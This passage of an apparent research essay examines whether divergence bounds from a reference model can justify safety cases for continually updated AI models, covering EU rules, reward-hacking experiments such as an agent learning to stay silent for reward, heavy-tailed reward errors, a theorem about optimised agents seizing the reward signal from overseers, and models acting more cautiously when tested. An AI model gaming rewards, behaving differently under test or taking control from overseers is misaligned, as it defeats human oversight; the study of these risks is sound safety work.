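The remaining problem is how to obtain a value for $\gamma$. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. Every failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one, so engineers can be nearly certain that the new system is no worse. Removing a known bug also justifies some confidence, which engineers can base on how often past fixes made things worse. Retraining an assistant on customers' ratings fits neither case, because it optimizes for customer satisfaction rather than for fewer harms. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which practitioners had expressed this kind of confidence as a number.

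### Similar models under the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The Code's chairs drafted that chapter on the assumption that it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. Every signatory has to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

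A model can serve as a safe reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with the risks judged acceptable and a report delivered to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
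3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. After going through the Code's process for identifying risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
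3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The Code requires the developer to allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but does not specify how wide it must be.

In return, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for that risk. This can save substantial time, because the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The status can also reduce or remove other parts of the full assessment. If the reference later loses its own status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks were never acceptable, the developer has six months to find another safe reference or complete everything it skipped. The appendix does not itself require the developer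 to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, although the developer must still keep assessing and reducing risks under the Code's general duty.

Under these conditions, the developer compares the two models' scores, risk scenarios and known differences, but does not measure how far their outputs diverge. A clear advantage of this comparison is that it distinguishes changes that reduce risk from changes that increase it. A model that refuses every request for help with hacking may diverge widely from its predecessor and still be safer. The Code would let it pass on that risk, while a limit on divergence would stop it. But the Code considers only differences that the developer knows about or thinks to test for, and a divergence figure can pick up changes that nobody was looking for.

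The condition on market date seems to me the weakest part. The railway rules require a reference to be proven in use and to meet current standards for approval. But under the Code, an older model can qualify because it was already on sale, its developer understands it, and nobody has good reason to think it unacceptable. A measured reference risk would be much stronger evidence.

### Changes declared in advance

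Regulators have also tried assessing a change before it happens. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the developer of a high-risk system that continues to learn, such as one used in hiring, set out future changes to the system and its performance at the first conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements). If the technical documentation describes those changes, they do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes. This rule applies to high-risk systems, while the Code of Practice covers general-purpose models.

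US law has had a more detailed version for medical devices since December 2022. Manufacturers can change a device without a new application if the change follows a "predetermined change control plan" that the regulator has already accepted. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. The regulator may set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

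The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this law to devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. A company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might declare that it will retrain the software for new scanners, test each version on a fixed set of scans, and release only versions that find at least as many strokes as before. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still need a new submission and that the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which.

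The statute also specifies which version to compare against. Many devices reach the US market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate. Only the version that the regulator cleared or approved before any planned changes may be a predicate, so a manufacturer cannot move the starting point with each update.

Under a plan of this kind, the developer must show that the change is of a type the regulator has reviewed and that the new version passed the agreed tests, but need not show that it behaves much like the old version. This suits updates with a stated purpose better than live training on user feedback, where the developer chooses a reward and finds out afterwards what the model learned. For example, Cursor's engineers did not plan for Composer to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, so they could hardly have declared that change in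 advance. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, updates also changed decisions outside their declared range.

### Re-assuring only part of a model

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, describe how a developer might redo only part of a safety case after retraining. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep much of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. They would like to do the same with the safety case, in three stages:

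1. The developer builds the original safety case, looks through it for assumptions that might stop being true, and sets up a monitor for each. If the case for a speech recogniser relies on training data from adult voices, for example, a monitor checks whether children have started to use it.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to change the model, experts work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. Retraining may not be necessary. Restricting where the system operates is sometimes enough.
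3. If the developer does retrain, it repeats only the affected parts of the assurance process, then updates the safety case and the monitors.

Picardi and colleagues have no strategy yet for partially assuring a model that learns incrementally, and they acknowledge that even a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects. Keeping part of a network fixed does not solve this, because new layers can use the old ones differently. A developer could probably keep the records of how it collected and labelled the old data, but not the test results, because those describe the whole model's behaviour. The second stage also relies on human judgement, which would be difficult to fit between releases five hours apart.

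The proposal is still useful because it starts from the reasoning in the safety case. Each monitor checks an assumption that a particular claim depends on, so when an alarm goes off, the developer knows which claim to re-examine. With only an overall divergence figure, the developer would know just that something had changed.

### Divergence as a trigger for re-evaluation

The drift bounds that Oxford AIGI lists may have an advantage over constant testing, because a model that learns continuously might learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. The EU Code seems to allow drift to trigger lighter evaluations. It already asks developers to define and justify the points at which they will run these evaluations. Drift is not among its examples, which include elapsed time and training compute, but the list is open.

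A divergence measure can be weaker when it is used as a trigger for re-examination than when it is used as a premise about risk. A premise about risk has to hold however the update changed the model, so it needs a bound strong enough to limit the rate of harm. A trigger only has to go off when harmful behaviour may have changed, so it can be based on an estimate. If it goes off too often, the developer loses time, but the system is no less safe.

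This view has a problem when an update does not set off the trigger, because the developer then releases it based on the old evidence and in effect claims that an update this close to the reference is still safe enough. This repeats the reference argument without the risk figure. The measure therefore has to be sensitive to the harms in the safety case, and the developer has to justify the threshold.

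The sensitivity of a divergence measurement depends heavily on which conversations the developer measures. In the earlier example, an update raised the assistant's rate of harm from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the divergence was only about 0.00036 nats. Suppose that all the harm came from the one conversation in a thousand that concerned electrical repairs. Within those conversations, the rate of harm would have risen from 0.1% to 10%, and the divergence would be about 0.37 nats, a thousand times as large. A few hundred conversations about repairs would probably be enough to reveal the change, but the operator would first have to suspect a problem with electrical repairs.

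A particular threshold is harder to justify. The operator could derive it from the KL inequality, but a fivefold cap would then require an alarm at 0.000008 nats. Almost any update worth making would probably exceed that, so the operator would be back to evaluating every version.

The operator could also set the threshold by fully assessing past updates and seeing how large the divergence was when harm increased. Suppose 50 past updates fell below the threshold and none made the assistant worse. The operator could then say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of such updates make it worse, provided future updates resemble past ones. If the operator treats this as 94% confidence that the next update is no worse, then under the formula from Littlewood and colleagues, each release would need about 2,900 harmless test conversations beforehand. I think this is the most promising way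 to use divergence under this view, because it turns closeness into the one quantity their method needs and relies on fresh tests for the rest.

However, to know that a past update did not raise the rate of harm from 2 to 20 in a million, the operator would have needed well over 100,000 conversations with that version alone. Fifty such assessments would be a very large undertaking. For harms that occur once in a few hundred conversations, the same assessments look quite feasible.

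The EU Code's benchmark comparison has the same weakness. If one model causes harm in one conversation per million and another in 100 per million, a benchmark of 500 ordinary conversations will give both a perfect score about 95% of the time. Equal scores would therefore be almost no evidence that the models are equally safe.

In the Code's defence, many of its benchmarks would measure what a model can do when testers push it, rather than how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. If a model cannot help design a weapon even when experts push it hard, how often it does so for ordinary users matters much less. Comparing scores is therefore reasonable for a harm that requires an ability the model lacks, but it works poorly for one the model could cause at any time and rarely does, such as leaking a customer's address. It also fails if the model has learned to behave more cautiously in tests, as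 CodeBot might have. A divergence measured on real customers' conversations could reveal that change even if the benchmark scores stayed the same, but somebody would still have to read the conversations to see whether the new behaviour was harmful.

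## The view that a small divergence does not restrain an optimised model

Sceptics of the reference argument expect training to find any high-scoring misbehaviour that a divergence limit allows. Some point to the reference model, which often only imitates the people whose behaviour the developer trusts. Others point to the reward, which can contain errors so large that a model gains from exploiting them even very rarely.

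### Imitators and the people they imitate

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the way developers usually build language models. They train a base model to predict human text, then apply reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the base model. They hope the optimised model will avoid anything that people would not do, but the penalty measures distance from the base model, which only approximates those people.

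KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to a third. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a trusted person always reports tails, an imitator reports heads 0.5% of the time, and an optimised model copies the imitator exactly. The divergence of the person from the imitator is about 0.005 nats, and that of the model from the imitator is zero, but the divergence of the model from the person is infinite because the model sometimes reports heads and the person never does. It stays infinite however rarely the imitator reports heads, as long as it sometimes does.

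Prediction training reduces the first of these numbers, which is an average over what people actually do. It is much less effective at preventing the imitator from doing things people never would. Suppose the support assistant's reference model learned from transcripts of staff who never gave out another customer's address. The model could match the staff to within 0.00001 nats per conversation and still give out an address once in 100,000 conversations, which is the operator's entire allowance for harm.

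### After an unprecedented event

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that might be generating people's actions. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which favours simpler explanations, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes their actions.

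Now suppose that something happens for the first time. Call this event $E$, the reward function $U$, and the imitator $\xi$. For any target score $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy that beats the target and whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most $\Delta$ bits, where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant that covers the code for searching through policies. The proof constructs the policy as follows:

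1. Take any program that might describe the people. Write a second program that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows it.
2. The second program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.
3. Until $E$ happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of observation can change the ratio of their weights.
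4. Adding up over all programs, the imitator gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its belief to the idea that people will start maximising the reward after $E$. A policy that does so is therefore within $\Delta$ bits of the imitator.

The people being imitated might never behave this way, but the imitator assigns the behaviour some probability because it has no data on them in that situation. The optimised policy then makes this unlikely behaviour nearly certain. It can also imitate them until an unprecedented event occurs, using none of its divergence allowance, and use it all afterwards. Cohen and colleagues worry most about an agent that could get the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal from its human overseers.

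More training data barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and affects it only because the unprecedented events still to come may take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest such description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. After a billion steps, for example, the trillionth step is still in the future and takes very few words to describe. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

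How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of $\Delta$, which nobody can compute exactly. If it were 300 bits, or about 208 nats, a limit of 10 nats on everything the agent ever does would exclude this particular policy. But a small limit per token can allow a large total divergence over a long task. An agent that diverges from its reference by 0.01 nats per token reaches a total of 1,000 nats after 100,000 tokens.

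The ideal imitator also differs from a neural network. Cohen and colleagues call Solomonoff induction unrealistic and regard their reliance on it as the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that if a perfectly careful reasoner has this problem, increasingly careful machine learning systems may have it too. This argument is a reason for concern, but it does not show how much probability a real network assigns to reward-maximising behaviour in a new situation.

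They do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure, and they show that a limit on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, would do worse. Under such a limit, the only actions to become more likely would be those that maximise the reward, even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that whatever is impossible under the reference stays impossible. This offers protection when a system blocks certain actions outright, but it does less for an ordinary language model, which gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

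### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment, reported in 2024, with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that was then close to the state of the art. One copy of the model played a student. The agent, which started from the same base model, played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were, as scored by a separate sentiment model. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

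At first they used a constant penalty per token, as developers commonly do. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the agent did not learn. They then built a KL limit into the agent, giving it a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. They ran three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

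With a limit of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats trying and had moderate success. For both agents, most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silences, the base model also assigned more probability to further silence, so continuing added little divergence.

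GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without changing the total divergence budget, the average divergence per token halved. Yet the proportion of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The agent needed to diverge only once to change the course of the conversation, and a longer conversation gave it more time to benefit. For this reason, they advise developers to look at total divergence. An operator who reported only a per-token average could make a model look closer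 to its reference by measuring longer conversations.

A budget of 10 nats is generous for a safety case, because an agent within it can almost always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 episodes. The inequality for KL bounds already allowed this. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find such behaviour without anyone specifying it. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from the human data than from the base model. This seems likely, but it is a guess, since they did not count such conversations in the data.

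Staying silent was harmless, and it was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment therefore did not test the theorem's assumption that the best-scoring policies are simple to describe.

### Rare errors in the reward

The second argument would apply even if the reference model were exactly the source the developer trusts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true value plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They show that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how common extreme errors are under the reference model.

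An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the chance is $1/x^3$, for example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. Suppose an updated model produces them 1% of the time. Its average reward rises by about 15, and its divergence from the original model is about 0.15 nats. A model that instead produces errors above a million, once in 100,000 outputs, gains the same reward with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Making the errors larger and rarer in this way can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without reducing the gain in reward.

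If the chance of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, which is a light tail, either of these strategies requires a divergence of about 10 nats to gain about 10 units of reward. Choosing rarer errors no longer reduces the divergence needed for a given gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a small enough divergence produces only a small change in average reward.

So when the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some models get enormous rewards at almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference. They need not be more harmful either. For a safety case, the more worrying possibility is that the severity of harm is itself heavy-tailed, because the same theorem then applies to severity. A support assistant that leaks customer data might usually reveal one address and very occasionally the entire customer list. A tiny KL divergence would then allow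 a very large rise in expected harm. (Strictly, a quantity with an upper limit cannot be heavy-tailed, so what matters is how far the pattern continues.)

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

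This is fairly good evidence that those two reward models did not have the problem. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. A developer can also rule out heavy tails in the reward by capping it. If customers rate the support assistant from one to five stars, no conversation can earn more than five, but the cap does not limit how much harm a conversation can do.

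Light-tailed errors do not make optimisation safe on their own, because the guarantee that true value will rise also requires the errors to be independent of that value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have noisy scores. Selecting the highest scores then selects mediocre answers. They think this kind of dependence explains why OpenAI researchers got worse results when they optimised too much against small reward models. A commenter on the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, argues that almost nothing is predictable without independence, so the outcome might be catastrophic or might not matter at all.

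### Penalties other than KL

One response is to use a penalty that grows faster. The chi-squared divergence averages the likelihood ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right] - 1$$

This reverses the incentive in the heavy-tailed example. The penalty for producing errors above 1,000 is now about 100,000 units, and the penalty for producing the rarer errors above a million is about 100 million. The protection works for any error whose variance under the reference is finite.

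Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a guarantee on this divergence. They assume that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a correlation $\rho > 0$ with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. If $G$ is the gain in true reward over the reference and $\tilde{G}$ is the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations under the reference, then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

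If a developer can show that the right-hand side is positive, then the true reward has risen too. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a related reason to prefer chi-squared: it measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy carries over to a new policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to differences in occupancy measures, the distributions of the situations each policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. Developers usually apply it to differences in the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the reference policy's, but patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but they can be very different for an agent that works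 over many steps.

In four simulated tasks, the best occupancy penalty always did better than the best action penalty. For diabetes treatment, the true score was about -73,000 under the reference policy and -599,000 with no penalty. The KL penalty on actions left the score at about -73,000, while the chi-squared occupancy penalty improved it to -48,000. In an experiment with a language model, the reference scored 16.37, KL scored 16.81, and chi-squared did only slightly better than KL at 16.94.

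In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this guarantee weak against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. They train policies directly against that worst case, and these policies had better worst-case results in five environments. But neither method constrains the true reward in situations that the reference policy never reaches. The worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low, so both guarantees exclude policies that reach those situations.

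These methods protect average reward, whereas the support assistant's safety case is about a rare event. If address leaks are rare and the penalty assumed for them is moderate, a proxy that ignores them could correlate almost perfectly with the true reward. With a reference risk of 2 in a million, a chi-squared divergence of 1 still allows harm in 0.14% of conversations, about 140 times the operator's limit. Most systems trained on human feedback also still used KL as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

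### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the imitator. Their design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), in which the imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it is learning from. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

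If the correct model of the person is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, so any policy within a given KL distance of the imitator is also within that distance of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. In a toy example, it learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's clients, choosing among about half a million models. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked for help about 490 times, or with roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client left. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than this result. With equal starting weights for the models, it limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking to about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to be a practical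 limit. It also requires the developer to include the correct model of the person being imitated from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often infeasible.

For language models, nobody yet knows how to compute a faithful version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models together might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind that developers could run. It draws an output from one of several models and is likely to reject it if too few of the others give it a high probability. It gives no answer after a set number of rejections. The user has to choose how many models to assume are safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the procedure's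 theoretical control over risk as only partial.

This kind of caution also limits what an agent can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replies that a developer who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third disagrees because a developer can easily reward a cure for malaria without recognising every step towards it as normal. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance. This limit would matter less for a support assistant, whose operator mostly wants it to behave like good staff.

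### What a cap on the ratio changes

The argument from heavy tails fails against a likelihood-ratio bound, because the bound limits how much expected severity can rise, however heavy the tail. The strategies in the example above depended on making some outputs 10 million or 10 trillion times as likely. Capping the likelihood ratio at 5 for the teacher's whole side of the transcript would also have limited silence to five times its frequency under the base model.

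Such a bound does not remove the gap between an imitator and the people it imitates. In the theorem about unprecedented events, the reward-maximising policy makes no sequence of actions more than $2^\Delta$ times as likely as the imitator does, so it satisfies a very loose likelihood-ratio bound as well as a KL bound. A tight cap is more useful, but the operator still has to know how likely the imitator is to respond dangerously to a new event, and tests on ordinary conversations do not measure that.

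One advantage of caps over KL here is that they can be multiplied together. If the updated model is within a factor $c$ of the imitator, and the imitator is within $c'$ of the trusted people, the updated model is within $c \times c'$ of those people. The imitator that asks for help has a $c'$ of 1 for the actions it chooses itself, whenever its guarantee holds. Ordinary training does not provide a $c'$, and no finite $c'$ exists if the imitator gives any probability to something people never do. The support assistant's operator therefore has to start from a measured rate of address leaks under the reference model. Multiplying a cap by the staff's leak rate of zero would give a bound of zero, even though the assistant could still leak addresses.

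## Is the reference model's own risk known?

A likelihood-ratio bound limits risk only relative to the reference model, so the reference model's own risk has to be measured. If the limit is 10 harmful conversations per million and the likelihood ratio is capped at 5, the support assistant's operator has to show that the reference model causes harm in no more than 2 conversations per million.

### What a clean test record shows

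Suppose testers run $n$ independent conversations with the reference model and find no harm. If the true rate of harm is $r$, the probability of a clean record is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time solves $(1-r)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is a 95% upper limit, because a model with a higher rate would have failed the test more than 95% of the time. To lower the limit to 2 per million, the operator needs about 1.5 million harmless conversations.

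Many adequate reference models would fail such a test. A model that causes harm in exactly 2 conversations per million would pass only 5% of the time, and one that does so in 1 per million would pass 22% of the time. The operator can allow for some harmful conversations by planning a longer test from the start:

| Harmful conversations found | Test length for a limit of 2 per million (cap of 5) | Test length for a limit of 5 per million (cap of 2) |
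|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 1 | 2.4 million | 0.9 million |
| 3 | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 8.5 million | 3.4 million |

Testing the updated model directly would take only 300,000 harmless conversations, because its limit is 10 per million. Testing the reference takes $c$ times as many conversations as testing one update, where $c$ is the cap, so the reference argument saves testing only if the operator uses it for more than $c$ updates. A company that ships a version every five hours reaches that number in about a day, but one that ships two a year would do better to test each version.

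The support assistant holds 1.5 million conversations every four and a half days, so collecting enough of them is easier than recognising the harmful ones. At two minutes per conversation, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read them all. An automated grader is much cheaper, but the calculation counts any harmful conversation the grader misses as harmless. The test conversations also have to come from the same mix of inputs as the live ones.

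### Rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both consider software, such as aircraft controls, that must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. To show this by testing, under the $3/n$ rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would still take about 340 years.

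Butler and Finelli also reject a common workaround, in which several teams write the same program separately and engineers multiply the failure probabilities. That calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, but experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini add that if assessors start with no strong opinion about a system and then see it run for $t$ hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has had 1.5 million conversations without causing harm has about an even chance of causing harm in the next 1.5 million.

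Conversations are easier to collect than flight hours, so the support assistant's limit is feasible to verify. But if the operator could tolerate a harm only once in a billion conversations, collecting a long enough record without that harm would take 25 years of the assistant's traffic, or 125 years with a cap of 5.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to try to measure rare harms with fewer samples. They sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in a million times, and the copy gives it once in ten. Each such reply from the copy then counts as 1/100,000 of a harmful reply. A thousand samples from the copy would contain about 100 such replies,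 giving a weighted average of about one in a million.

To make the copy, they take the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add it to the activations as the copy generates text. They can also blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They test combinations of these methods on a tenth of the test queries and keep the one that should give the least noisy estimates.

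Angell and colleagues tested their method on five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests. Its estimates were similar to those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The ordinary samples also showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request.

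These rates are for particular harmful requests, but the operator needs a rate over everything customers ask. The difference matters because harmless-looking changes in wording had very large effects. The model Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 1.5 in a thousand for a paraphrase. If one customer in a thousand used a phrasing like the second, that phrasing alone would add 1.5 harmful conversations per million. Angell and colleagues leave estimating rates over ordinary prompts to future work, along with multi-turn conversations and models that reason before answering.

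The method's estimates are right on average but are not upper limits. Suppose the assistant leaks addresses in two ways, each once in a million conversations: it gives in to persuasive callers, and it confuses customers with the same name. A copy that is more willing to comply would give in far more often but might confuse customers no more often than the original does. A thousand samples from the copy would then almost certainly miss the second kind of leak. The estimate would be half the true rate, and nothing in the data would show the error.

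A better copy can reduce this risk but not remove it. Probabilities sum to one, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely, and the harmful ones might be among those. Unless the developer knows something about where the harm lies, $n$ samples from any model cannot guarantee an upper limit below about $3/n$.

### Extrapolating a trend

A developer who also has a version of the model with less safety training can estimate the original's risk by extrapolation. Blending the two versions' scores for each next token in different proportions gives a series of intermediate models, in which harm is common enough to measure. Suppose harm occurs in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of conversations when the original makes up 50%, 60% and 70% of the blend. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of these rates predicts a rate of one in a million for the original alone, and several thousand conversations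 are enough to measure the three rates. But the developer has no data beyond 70%. If the rate fell by a factor of 8 for each further 10 percentage points, instead of 10, the true figure would be about twice the prediction. This method can also miss kinds of harm that are no more common in the less safe version.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a larger one. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, convert it into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the average number of queries needed to find one scoring at least that high. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima,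 gives reasons to expect such a line, but it does not guarantee that a particular test set reaches far enough into the tail for the line to hold.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment, which is closer to what the operator needs. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

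Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement that mixing bleach and vinegar makes chlorine gas. This is quick to compute but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers, and its predictions for the worst query were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. However, those failures were common enough to appear in 100 to 500 samples per query.

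Forecasts like these could help a developer decide where to look for problems. But they do not establish the first premise, because an upper limit in a safety case should be wrong at most 5% of the time, and about a third of these forecasts were too low. A 20-fold error in the reference risk would matter more than the operator's cap of 5. The method also assumes that live queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

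Another approach reaches a rare event through more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produce the worst behaviour, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each of six stages keeps the worst tenth, the last group represents one prompt in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the models' internals. But the search relies on behaviour that comes in degrees, like the extremely long and repetitive answers they measured. An assistant may leak an address without having given any sign that it was close to doing so. They also used a formula to generate their prompts, and say that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

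### Limits from below

A lower bound on a risk is easier to guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Its algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. Once an answer has become harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the algorithm adds the whole branch's probability to a running total. The total never exceeds the true probability of harm, however badly the algorithm chooses its branches, so it is a lower bound that holds with certainty and needs no confidence level.

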